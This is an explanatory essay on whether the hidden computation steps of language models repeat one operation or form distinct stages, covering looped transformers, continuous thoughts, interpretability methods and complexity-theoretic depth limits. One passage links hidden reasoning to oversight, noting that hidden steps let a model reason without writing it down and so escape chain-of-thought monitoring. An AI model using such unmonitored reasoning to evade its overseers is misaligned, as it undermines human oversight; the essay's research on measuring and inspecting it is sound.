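# Uniform Depth versus Distinct Stages in the Latent Reasoning of Language Models

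## Where hidden steps occur and what it means for them to be the same

Latent reasoning is the part of a language model's work on a question that never appears as text. Language models produce text in tokens, which are roughly words or pieces of words, and many models now reach hard answers by first writing out intermediate steps, a practice known as chain of thought. A model also performs a long series of internal calculations to produce each token, and engineers have several ways of lengthening that series without adding any text. Researchers disagree about what the added calculations do. One view, called uniform depth here, is that they repeat one useful operation more times. Another, called distinct stages, is that they split the problem between them, with each doing a different job. A third possibility is that the model hardly uses them. Part of the disagreement arises because "the same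 step" has at least four meanings.

### What a layer does

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: for a given token it scores the tokens it can see, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and brings over a weighted mixture of what those tokens hold. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately, with two matrix multiplications and a simple nonlinear function between them. Leaving out a rescaling operation, one layer computes

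*a* = *x* + attention(*x*), then *x′* = *a* + feedforward(*a*).

The plus signs mean that each part adds to the vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers. What one layer writes there stays until a later layer removes it, so layer 9 can use a result from layer 2 as easily as one from layer 8.

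Hardware can process all positions of a given text at once within a layer, but it must run the layers in order, because each layer takes as input a sum that includes the previous layer's output. The model's serial depth is the number of operations that must happen one after another, and adding processors does not reduce it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, and feeds it back into the first layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that in an ordinary transformer this written token is the only route from late layers back to early ones. If a chain of dependent calculations is too long for one pass through the layers, the model has to write part of it as text.

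### Three ways to add hidden steps

The simplest way to add hidden steps is to stack more layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Each layer has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In Vaswani and colleagues' design, the feed-forward weights are the same at every position within a layer but differ between layers, so the architecture allows layer 7 to compute something different from layer 6.

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) describes a block of *k* layers looped *L* times as having as many parameters as a *k*-layer model and as much depth as a *kL*-layer one. Each execution of a layer counts as a virtual layer. Some designs loop only the middle layers. The 3.5-billion-parameter model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues) has two layers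 that take the input in, four that repeat, and two that produce the output. At 32 loops, its eight physical layers become 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 virtual layers. Training used a random number of loops for each text, which lets a user choose the number when running the model.

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe looped models both as deep transformers whose layers share weights and as a hidden chain of thought that each pass refines. The layers share weights by construction, but the idea that each pass amounts to a "thought" is a hypothesis that needs testing.

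Continuous thoughts make the loop longer still. The model runs through all its layers, and its final hidden vector becomes the next input in place of a word. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that trains a model to do this gradually. Training starts on questions with fully written solutions. At stage *k*, continuous thoughts replace the first *k* written steps, and the model has to predict the remaining text. With one thought per step, a three-step solution becomes one thought and two written steps, then two thoughts and one written step, then three thoughts and the answer. Although the schedule replaces the steps in order, the training objective scores only the remaining text, so it doesn't require each thought to do the same work as the step it replaced. Hao and colleagues stress that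 the objective rewards thoughts for helping to predict what comes later, whether or not they compress what was removed.

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) drops the gradual schedule and trains one model as both teacher and student. As teacher, the model learns to write out the reasoning and the answer. As student, it sees the question, produces six continuous thoughts and then answers. In every layer, an extra penalty pulls the student's hidden vectors towards the teacher's, but only at the token just before the answer (the colon in "The answer is:"). Shen and colleagues remove the last written step from the teacher's text because the teacher could otherwise copy its result, leaving the student nothing useful to imitate. On grade-school arithmetic problems, a small GPT-2 model trained this way got 43.7% right, compared with 44.1% for written reasoning and 19.1% for answering directly.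 We cannot tell from overall accuracy which of the six thoughts the model relied on, and the training does not tie any of them to a particular step of the written solution.

### Counting the steps of a 12-layer model

A 12-layer transformer, the size of the smallest GPT-2, applies 12 layers in sequence in one pass. Looping the whole stack four times gives 48 layers in sequence. Using six continuous thoughts gives 84, because six passes produce the thoughts and a seventh turns the last one into an answer.

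Layers are a rough unit, and new architectures make it hard to decide what counts as one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore measure depth as the longest path through the elementary operations that does not pass through something a human could read, such as a written token. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refine this and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of length *d* and a text of *S* tokens:

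depth ≈ *L* · (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17).

The logarithms appear because hardware can add *n* numbers in only log₂ *n* rounds, by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. With *d* = 768 and *S* = 1,024, each layer takes 67 sequential operations.

| 12-layer model | Layers in sequence | Operations in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary pass | 12 | 804 |
| Whole stack looped four times | 48 | 3,216 |
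| Six continuous thoughts, then the answer | 84 | 5,628 |
| One pass with 50 pause tokens in the text | 12 | 804 |

A model that wrote six reasoning tokens before its answer would also run 84 layers, but a readable token would interrupt the hidden computation after every 12 layers.

Pause tokens, in the last row of the table, differ from the other entries. A pause token is a contentless extra token that gives the model more positions to compute with before it must answer. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) appended 10 or 50 of them to questions and ignored the model's output until the last one. Like continuous thoughts, pause tokens fill the gap between question and answer with positions that hold no words. But a continuous thought feeds a finished result from layer 12 into layer 1, whereas a pause token feeds in the same learned vector every time, so the model processes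 all 50 positions in parallel. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) says that padding controls the width of a computation and looping controls its depth.

Width still helps. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, found that two-layer models could learn to tell whether a string has an odd number of ones when given pause tokens, but seemed unable to learn this without them. In Goyal and colleagues' tests, a one-billion-parameter model gained 18 points on a reading-comprehension benchmark when pauses were present throughout training. Gains across the tasks were much smaller when pauses were added only in the final stage. Goyal and colleagues had also raised the possibility beforehand that a model would skip the delay, a concern that applies to every kind of hidden step.

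### A worked example: eight nodes and a function

One small problem makes the competing views concrete. Take eight nodes and a function *f* that sends each node to another:

1→4, 2→8, 3→6, 4→7, 5→3, 6→1, 7→2, 8→5.

Starting from node 1, four applications of *f* lead to 4, 7, 2 and then 8, so the answer is 8. Each application is a hop, and the nodes 4, 7 and 2 are bridge states, results the model must find before it can take the next hop. Experimenters draw new arrows for each problem, so the model cannot store the answer in its weights. Following the path one hop at a time takes four lookups in a row, but composing *f* with itself takes fewer rounds.

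Several recent experiments use puzzles similar to this one. Such puzzles are useful because the correct intermediate result is known at every point, so a researcher can check whether and when "7" appears inside the model.

### Four senses of "the same step"

The architecture determines whether steps use the **same weights**, so anyone can check this by reading the code. The iterations of a loop share weights, and so do continuous thoughts, since every thought passes through the whole model again. Ordinary layers each have their own weights.

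Two steps perform the **same operation** if they apply the same rule to the state they receive. In the example, a step that turns "now at 4" into "now at 7" and would also turn "now at 2" into "now at 8" performs the operation *move along the arrow*, wherever it occurs in the sequence. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) offers evidence of this kind of sameness from a three-layer looped model trained on walks of up to 11 hops and run on walks of 29. Researchers replaced the hidden vector at the point the walk had reached with one from elsewhere, then checked which node the model favoured next. The same replacement procedure worked at different hop numbers, as expected if the model applies a single rule at each hop.

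Two steps have the **same effect** if removing either one harms the answer by the same amount. They have the **same role** if they carry out the same sub-task, such as matching nodes to their arrows, taking a hop, or preparing the answer for output. Roles need to be described at a sensible level of detail. The second and third hops yield different nodes, but if that were enough to give them different roles, any computation would count as having distinct stages.

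Shared weights do not guarantee a shared operation, because a fixed block can compute different things on different inputs. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) demonstrates this on graph walks. The experimenters froze a looped model, let it run six loops on an eight-hop question, and placed a small trainable linear map in front of one further loop. The map acts on each token alone, so the frozen block has to do any lookup in the graph. The extra loop landed one hop further along 48.2% of the time without the map and 99.6% with it. Other maps sent the same block to other targets. This is evidence of what the block can do when steered, and an unsteered model may not vary its loops in the same way, but it does rule out inferring the operation from the weights.

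Conversely, four ordinary layers could each learn their own copy of the lookup and so perform the same operation with different weights.

Steps that are the same in either sense can still have effects of different sizes. Newton's method for the square root of 2 applies the same formula at every step, yet from a starting guess of 1 the first correction is 0.5, the second about 0.08 and the third about 0.002. A looped model can behave similarly. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), a two-layer block that ran for 16 loops, more than the number of hops, finished its walk by loop 12 in two of three training runs, and no further hop became readable in the remaining loops. Steps with equal effects can also have different roles. Suppose one step matches nodes to arrows and the next follows an arrow. If deleting either one leaves the model guessing among eight nodes, a researcher who measured only the drop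 in accuracy would call the two steps alike.

Whether hidden steps are the same also depends on what counts as a step. With continuous thoughts, each step is a full pass through 12 layers. Every pass might run the same routine while the layers within it specialise, which would make the model uniform across thoughts but staged across layers.

### Three claims and what they predict

Uniform depth, in the strict sense, means that every loop applies the same operation. In the example, the hidden state "now at 7" should then lead to 2 in the next loop, whether the model reached that state early or late. If a researcher copies the state from loop 2 into loop 5, the walk should continue from there. Extra loops should also let the model follow more hops than it was trained on, as long as errors do not accumulate.

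On the distinct-stages view, different loops have different roles. Here the first loop might match nodes to arrows, the middle loops might follow the arrows, and the last might prepare the answer. Removing the first loop should then make the model fail even one-hop questions, and an early loop should apply the wrong operation to a state moved there from a late loop. More loops would help only by lengthening a stage that had too few. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) contrast "homogeneous extra depth" with "staged functionality" in Coconut and CODI. They favour the second, partly because they found that the thoughts had unequal effects. By the distinctions above, unequal effects alone would not show which view is right.

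If the model hardly uses the hidden steps, removing or scrambling them should change few answers, and a model trained without them should do about as well. Researchers have to test the claim that the steps are hardly used alongside the others, because they can often find a clear pattern in hidden states even when the answer does not depend on that pattern.

A model can combine uniform depth with distinct stages. Geiping and colleagues built one with separate layers for taking in the input and producing the output, and a repeated core between them.

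The distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to run more steps. Geiping and colleagues' model scored 49% on a set of easy science questions with 4 loops, 65% with 8, 69.5% with 16 and 69.9% with 32. Either a repeated operation that has finished its work or a set of stages that are all complete would produce that curve. On harder problems, more loops might help in the first case and do little in the second.

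Whether hidden steps are the same also matters for oversight. Developers and outside evaluators now monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and hidden steps let a model reason without writing it down. Sheffield and colleagues argue that companies should report how much hidden reasoning their models can do. The written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models, though Sheffield and colleagues regard the cause as unclear. Some reporting suggests that the model loops its layers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth sets only an upper limit on hidden reasoning, and 120 separate layers have about the same depth as two passes through 60. How hard the hidden reasoning would be to inspect depends on what the steps do. If they repeat one operation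 on states of one format, a tool that reads the current node after one loop should work after the others, whereas distinct stages could each require a new tool.

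## How experiments separate repetition from specialisation

Each hidden step produces a vector of several hundred or several thousand unlabelled numbers. Researchers can read these vectors by translating them into something recognisable, or intervene by altering them and checking whether the answer changes. The logit lens, linear probes and direct comparisons between steps are reading methods, ablation and activation patching are interventions, and early stopping has elements of both. If a researcher can read "7" from a hidden state, the state contains information about 7, but the model may not be using that state to produce its answer. Only an intervention can show that the answer depends on the state, although interventions have problems of their own.

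### Logit lens

The logit lens, which a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's output stage early, to the vector *h* from an intermediate layer:

*p* = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*)),

where norm rescales the vector, *W* is the unembedding (the matrix that gives every token a score) and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is the token the model would favour if it had to commit at that point. As *PatchLens* (2026) warns, it shows what information is present, and a later layer may overwrite it.

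If a looped model takes one hop per loop on the eight-node puzzle, uniform depth predicts that 4, 7, 2 and 8 will top the list after successive loops. If the loops instead have distinct roles, the kind of content should change. The list might show nothing recognisable while the model matches nodes to arrows, then a series of nodes, then the answer. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for a similar sign of step-by-step work, an intermediate result that climbs the list before the final answer does.

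Training fits the unembedding to the output of the last layer, and earlier layers may store the same information in another format. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this a critical limitation. Lu and colleagues found this problem in Huginn, the looped model that Geiping and colleagues built. On arithmetic questions, the logit lens decoded the state after the fourth layer of the repeated block as "inc", "unity" and "friendships". When they first passed the same state through the model's two output layers, they got "6", "5" and "1". For the block's first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the longer route gave words like "answer". Comparing those two layers through a single lens would suggest a large change of role, when only the format may have changed. In a looped model, comparing the same layer across loops avoids much of this problem, but models without loops have no such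 matched points.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) trains a correction for the mismatch at each layer. It reports that in the models BLOOM and OPT 125M, the plain lens often just returned the input token in more than half the layers. The plain lens is especially unreliable in early layers, where *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that it mostly gave rare tokens, probably because rare tokens make up most of the vocabulary.

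### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a quantity of interest, such as the node reached so far, from a model's hidden vectors. The researcher collects these vectors from many runs and labels each with the value of that quantity. The method does not rely on the output format.

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) probed a model computing chains of modular arithmetic. In the two-hop version, the model receives three numbers and has to compute *s*₂ = *x*₁*x*₂ + 1 and then *s*₃ = *s*₂*x*₃ + 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. From 3, 4 and 5 it should get 13 and then 16. Each probe multiplies a hidden vector of 256 numbers by a 50 × 256 matrix and picks the highest of the 50 scores, so guessing would succeed 2% of the time. Liang and Pan trained a separate probe for every combination of position, depth and quantity,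 or 896 probes for a sequence of seven numbers.

Training a separate probe for each step shows where information is, but training a probe on one step and using it on another is a better test of uniform depth. Uniform depth predicts that the probe will transfer, while distinct stages predict that it will fail or that different quantities will be readable at different steps. Neither outcome is decisive, because a probe can fail to transfer when the operation is the same but the format of the states has drifted, and it can transfer when different operations act on states of the same format.

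Probes also find information that the model does not use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found regions that predicted social emotions. The paper warns that probes, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. This can happen with probes because a random network still passes its input along in scrambled form, and a classifier can learn to unscramble it. A probe result therefore needs a control, such as the same probe on an untrained model. Liang and Pan trained their probes only on runs that ended in a correct answer, which suits a study of successful computation but does not show whether the bridge state is just as readable when the answer is wrong.

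### Early stopping

In this test, the researcher stops the computation after step *k* and has the model answer. In a looped model, the state goes straight from loop *k* to the output layers. If depth is uniform and each loop takes one hop, one loop should be enough for one-hop questions, two for two-hop questions, and so on. A staged model should fail on questions of every length until its last essential stage has run. The test needs questions of several lengths, because on four-hop questions alone both kinds of model would go from wrong to right near the end.

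A wrong answer after an early stop may only mean that the output layers received a state in an unfamiliar format. For example, a model that always ran six thoughts in training was never trained to answer after two. Geiping and colleagues reduce this risk by training with random numbers of loops.

Scoring can also make later steps look more useful than they are. Li and colleagues count a question as solved by step *k* if stopping at step *k* or any earlier step gives the right answer. The resulting curve cannot fall, even if later steps turn right answers into wrong ones, and lucky guesses can raise it. On a multiple-choice test with five options, six independent random guesses would include a correct one 74% of the time (1 − 0.8⁶). Answers from successive steps are far from independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but a gentle rise on such a test is still weak evidence that later steps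 add anything.

### Ablation, and a recurrence with identical steps

Ablation removes a step's contribution, usually by overwriting its state, and measures the damage. Common replacements are zeros, the average state, random noise and the state from a different run. Li and colleagues set one continuous thought at a time to zero and report the flip rate, the share of questions whose final answer changes, whether or not the new answer is correct. The flip rate differs between thoughts, which they use to argue for distinct stages. But identical steps can also have unequal effects, as a small example shows.

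Let the hidden state be a single number that starts at *h*(0) = 0, and let every step apply the same rule:

*h*(*t*+1) = 0.5 · *h*(*t*) + 1.

The next four states are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the fixed point 2. Now set *h*(*t*) to zero for one value of *t* and let the remaining steps run as usual. This introduces an error of size *h*(*t*), and each of the 4 − *t* remaining steps halves it, so the final value changes by

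0.5⁴⁻ᵗ · *h*(*t*).

That gives an error of 0.125 × 1 = 0.125 for *t* = 1, 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 for *t* = 2, 0.5 × 1.75 = 0.875 for *t* = 3, and 1.875 for *t* = 4. Zeroing the last state causes fifteen times as much error as zeroing the first, although the steps are identical, because early errors shrink over more steps and later states are further from zero.

Other interventions on the same recurrence give a completely flat profile:

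| Intervention | *t* = 1 | *t* = 2 | *t* = 3 | *t* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set *h*(*t*) to 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 1.875 |
| Set *h*(*t*) to 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Skip the update that produces *h*(*t*) | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Skipping any one of the four updates has the same effect, because the three that remain apply the same rule and give 1.75. Li and colleagues compared six ways of overwriting or perturbing a thought, and the profile over steps looked similar each time, so their pattern does not depend on the choice of zeros. But all six methods alter a state rather than skip an update, and a repeated operation can produce a stable, uneven profile when states are altered.

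Maps of influence between steps also need care, because a measured effect includes everything that travelled through the steps in between. Li and colleagues altered one thought, measured the effect on each later one, and took strong long-range effects as a sign that influence bypasses the intermediate steps. But a chain in which each step influences only the next would also show its strongest effects at the last step if each step doubled an error instead of halving it. Researchers can isolate a direct route with path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching* as letting a change reach only one chosen target.

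### States the model never meets

Zero is a legitimate state in the recurrence, because the process starts there, but it usually isn't one in a real model. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for a hidden state, and they consider the average a slightly better replacement. If the model gets the answer wrong after a step is zeroed, it may have needed that step, or the later layers may have malfunctioned on an input unlike anything in training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the second explanation could apply to their own results.

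Using real values does not always solve the problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometrical example. If natural states fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Some of these departures are harmless because changes in that direction do not affect later layers. Others activate pathways that normal inputs never use, and the model may then behave as the researcher predicted for the wrong reason. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags suspicious cases by measuring how far a patched state lies from the distribution of normal states.

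### Redundant steps

Redundancy can make an important step look useless. Suppose thoughts 3 and 4 both contain the node reached so far, and the model can answer from either. Removing just one of them changes nothing, but removing both makes the model fail. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found something similar in ordinary language models, where a later layer compensated for the ablation of an attention layer. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that work at about 70%, so ablation would still show about 30% of the layer's original contribution.

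Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some components oppose the main signal all along, in proportion to its strength, and that none switches on only after an ablation. As an invented example, if a neuron adds 10 points to the right answer and an opposing component subtracts 4 in response, deleting the neuron lowers the score by only 6, because the opposition disappears too. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models by gradually weakening the signal. Of the 81 components they examined, 68 responded reliably, and straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at others reasonably well. A backup that switched on only after a loss should have produced a bend. Under either explanation, a small drop in accuracy is poor evidence that a step contributes little, and researchers learn more by removing steps in groups or by leaving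 only one in place.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a state with one from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish copying from a successful run into a corrupted one, which tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the answer, from copying from a corrupted run into a successful one, which tests whether the original state was necessary. Patching in only one direction can miss components. If the model needs both of two components, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one does not recover it. If either component is enough, restoring either one recovers the answer, but corrupting only one does no harm.

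Patching could separate the two views in the eight-node puzzle. In one run, a model takes four hops from node 1 (4, 7, 2, 8), and in another it takes four hops from node 3 (6, 1, 4, 7). The state after loop 2 of the first run, "now at 7", is then copied into the second run. If every loop takes one hop, the answer depends only on how many loops remain, so it should be 5 if the state is inserted after loop 1, 8 after loop 2, and 2 after loop 3. A model with distinct stages should also give 8 when the state is inserted after loop 2, but should go wrong after loops 1 and 3. Ordinary patching copies between matching steps, so it cannot distinguish the two views. A failure at the other steps would not be conclusive either, since the copied state might include a count of the loops so far that is wrong for the second run.

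Patching also traces only what differs between the two runs. Both runs here use the same arrows, so patching may miss the components that process the arrows. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of corruption and the measure of success could change which components appeared to matter.

### When reading and intervening disagree

Liang and Pan applied several of these instruments to one small CODI model. The logit lens and the probes both found the bridge state *s*₂ at all six thoughts. They then copied states between problems that had the same last number but different bridge states. Copying at the first thought switched the model's answer to the other problem's answer in 80% of cases. At the fifth thought it did so in 0.5%, and at the sixth it had no such effect, even though the bridge state was still readable there.

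The comparison does not establish that the late thoughts are idle, because the order of the steps confounds it. Each thought feeds the next, so changing the first also alters the five that follow, while changing the sixth leaves five earlier copies of the old value for the model to draw on. Liang and Pan's own attention tests also suggest that the late thoughts are not idle. When they blocked the answer position from attending to any of the thoughts or the markers around them, accuracy fell to 4%. It was 80% with only the fourth thought unblocked and 28% with only the sixth. So a state can be readable without being needed, and the model may still be able to use a state it does not need.

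### Comparing steps directly

Researchers can also compare steps without decoding anything. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, 2026) measured how far a looped model's state after each loop was from its state after 128 loops, which they treat as an approximate fixed point. They also compared attention patterns, the full tables of attention weights, by squaring the difference between each pair of corresponding entries, adding up the squares and taking the square root.

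A model can repeat the same operation in every loop and still attend to different positions in the text. On a walk, the first hop should attend to the arrow 1→4 and the second to 4→7, so the raw attention patterns will differ. A test for uniform depth should therefore compare loops by role, checking whether each one attends to the arrow that leaves the current node.

Near-identical loops are also ambiguous because they may be doing nothing. Blayney and colleagues prove that as the states in a loop stop changing, the attention patterns must settle too, so stable attention is not independent evidence that the loops repeat a useful operation. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, can be close to 1 even while the states are still changing. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 to a state of length 1 gives a cosine of 0.71 between the old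 and new states, but adding it to a state of length 100 gives 0.99995. Blayney and colleagues saw this in some untrained models whose states kept growing, and they call the apparent convergence an illusion.

| Instrument | Uniform depth predicts | Distinct stages predict | Main ways to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Successive nodes become readable after successive loops | The kind of content changes | A new format looks like a new role |
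| Linear probe | A probe trained on one step works on others | Probes fail to transfer | The model may not use what the probe finds |
| Early stopping | Longer walks need more steps | No length works until the last essential stage | Unfamiliar states; lucky guesses |
| Ablation | Skipping any one step costs the same | Each removal breaks a particular sub-task | Unnatural states; redundancy; reading roles into unequal effects |
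| Activation patching | A state works when moved to another step | A state works only at its own step | Unnatural states; copying only between matching steps |
| Comparison of states or attention | Attention plays the same role each time | Its role changes | Idle loops look like repeated ones |

### Stronger evidence

Rearranging a computation, for example by swapping two steps, usually reveals more than damaging it. If layers 6 and 7 perform the same operation, swapping them should change little. If layer 6 matches nodes to arrows and layer 7 follows the arrows, swapping them should hurt performance. In the toy recurrence, swapping two applications of the full rule changes nothing, but the order matters once the rule is split into "halve" and "add 1". Starting from 0, halving and then adding gives 1, while adding and then halving gives 0.5. Different operations sometimes commute, as "add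 1" and "add 2" do, so a harmless swap does not prove that two steps are the same. The test is uninformative in a looped model, because the loops share their weights and swapping them leaves the model unchanged.

For loops and continuous thoughts, the corresponding test is to transplant a state from one step to another, as in the puzzle above. If depth is uniform, the transplant should produce particular wrong answers (5 in one place, 2 in another). A model is unlikely to give these by accident, so they are better evidence than a general loss of accuracy, which has many possible causes.

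The best evidence for distinct stages is a double dissociation, the neuropsychological term for damage that is selective in both directions. For example, disabling step A might stop a model from matching nodes to arrows but leave it able to take hops when a researcher supplies the matched state, while disabling step B does the reverse. Either result alone is not enough, because general damage tends to hurt the harder task first and so looks selective.

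These tests also need controls. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) identified the directions within each thought to which a model's error was most sensitive, and compared them with an equal number of random directions. On arithmetic, deleting the sensitive directions reduced accuracy, while deleting random ones did not. But amplifying either kind by up to 100 times changed answers at comparable rates. Without the random directions, they could have mistaken the effect of a very large change for evidence of what the sensitive directions normally do.

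## How the number of steps limits what can be computed

Experiments can show how a trained model uses its hidden steps, but determining what any model could compute with a given number of steps requires complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or hardware a problem needs. Compensating for missing depth can take a very large increase in width, but many problems need far less depth than they seem to. For example, a transformer with about eleven layers can follow a chain of a thousand hops.

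### Circuits of fixed depth

Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each compute one bit from other bits. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates between input and output.

The two classes of problems that matter most here are TC⁰ and NC¹. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits can solve it with a depth that stays fixed as the input length *n* grows and a size that grows no faster than some power of *n* (polynomial size). The gates can be AND, OR, NOT or threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set level. It can have any number of inputs, so it can take a vote over the whole input at once, much as attention can average over a whole text. In NC¹, a gate has at most two inputs, but the depth can grow in proportion to log *n*, so doubling the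 input length adds a constant number of levels.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that its numbers have about log *n* bits for a text of *n* tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this in 2023, and *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) builds on their result. A threshold circuit can compute a layer's weighted sums, rounding and calculations at single positions in a few levels. A circuit with a fixed number of levels can therefore compute a fixed number of layers, however long the text is. The limit on precision is essential, because a number with unlimited digits could store the whole text. But a model needs about log *n* bits to tell *n* positions apart, or about 20 bits for a million tokens.

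This limit might prevent a model from tracking five shuffled cups, though a fixed depth is enough for four. Suppose someone rearranges the cups *n* times, in any way they like each time, and the model has to give the final order. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that with five cups this is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so a fixed-depth threshold circuit that solved it could be used to build one for every other problem in the class.

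NC¹ contains TC⁰, and most theorists believe it is larger, but nobody appears to have proved it. AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists results from an unreleased OpenAI model under 40 headings in theoretical computer science, and none of them is a separation of these two classes. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP concerns circuits that add and multiply, and according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. So a paper that states that fixed-depth transformers cannot track five cups or evaluate nested logical formulas usually assumes, without saying so, that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

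### A limit that needs no conjecture

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a depth limit without any such condition. The limit applies to decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, in which the computation at each token can use only that token and earlier ones.

Their task resembles planning a journey from timetables. The first leg depends only on the starting station *i*₀. Every later leg depends on the station reached so far and on the day of travel, *w*. With *L* legs, the model has to compute

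*i*₁ = *f*₁(*i*₀), then *i*₂ = *f*₂(*w*₁, *i*₁), and so on up to *i*_L = *f*_L(*w*_{L−1}, *i*_{L−1}).

The prompt lists the timetables in reverse, with the last leg first, then the starting station, and finally the days. With *L* + 1 layers, the final token can fetch the starting station in the first layer and look up one leg in each of the others. The model's size, meaning the number of attention heads times their width times the bits per number, then needs to grow only as a power of log *n*. With *L* layers, the size has to grow as a power of *n*. The difference is very large for long texts, because squaring the length doubles log *n* but squares any power of *n*.

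The task is hard because the timetable entries come before the days in the prompt, so the computation at each entry cannot use the days. An entry for the second leg could be used to look up the third leg in advance, but its vector would have to store a separate answer for every possible day, and a small vector cannot hold them all. The proof treats each timetable as a party that can send a limited number of bits to later parties in each layer and receives nothing back from them. Chen and colleagues show that after each layer, many versions of the timetables not yet consulted have sent the same messages. This is still true of the last timetable after *L* layers, so the output at the final token is the same for two versions that require different answers.

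Earlier limits for models with several layers relied on conjectures. Chen and colleagues explain that a circuit needs about *n*² wires to imitate one attention layer, whereas the best lower bounds for threshold circuits of fixed depth were barely above *n*. They avoided this obstacle by using the one-way flow of information in decoder-only models. Their theorem allows arbitrary calculations at each position and a different network for each text length. It holds whether or not layers share weights, so 16 virtual layers face the same limit as 16 ordinary ones.

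The theorem's bound is too weak to constrain models of realistic size. It rules out models whose size is at most *n* to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so the limit for a million tokens is a size of about 1.06. A two-layer model with the width of the smallest GPT-2 and 16-bit numbers has a size of 12 × 64 × 16 = 12,288, so the theorem would apply to it only for texts of more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ tokens. The theorem does prove, without relying on any conjecture, that one missing layer can change how a model's size has to grow with the length of the text.

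### Pointer doubling

The timetable puzzle is hard to shortcut because the days are given last. If every hop uses the same complete map, far fewer rounds are needed.

Take the eight-node example again. Following the arrows from node 1 leads to 4, 7, 2 and 8, one lookup at a time. Alternatively, every node can keep a pointer, which at first is its own arrow. In each round, every node finds the node its pointer leads to and copies that node's pointer:

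new pointer of *x* = pointer of (pointer of *x*).

Node 1 starts with a pointer to 4. Node 4 points to 7, so after one round node 1 points to 7, two hops away. In the same round, node 7 updates its pointer from 2 to 8. In the second round, node 1 copies node 7's pointer to 8, which is the answer to the four-hop question.

| Node | Original arrow | After round 1 (2 hops) | After round 2 (4 hops) | After round 3 (8 hops) |
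|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 8 |

The last column returns every node to itself because these arrows form a single circuit of eight. Other distances can be found by combining columns. For six hops from node 1, the two-hop column gives 7, and the four-hop column then leads from 7 to 3. Twenty rounds would cover more than a million hops. However, doubling requires more parallel work. Two rounds take 16 lookups to answer a question that a simple walk answers in four.

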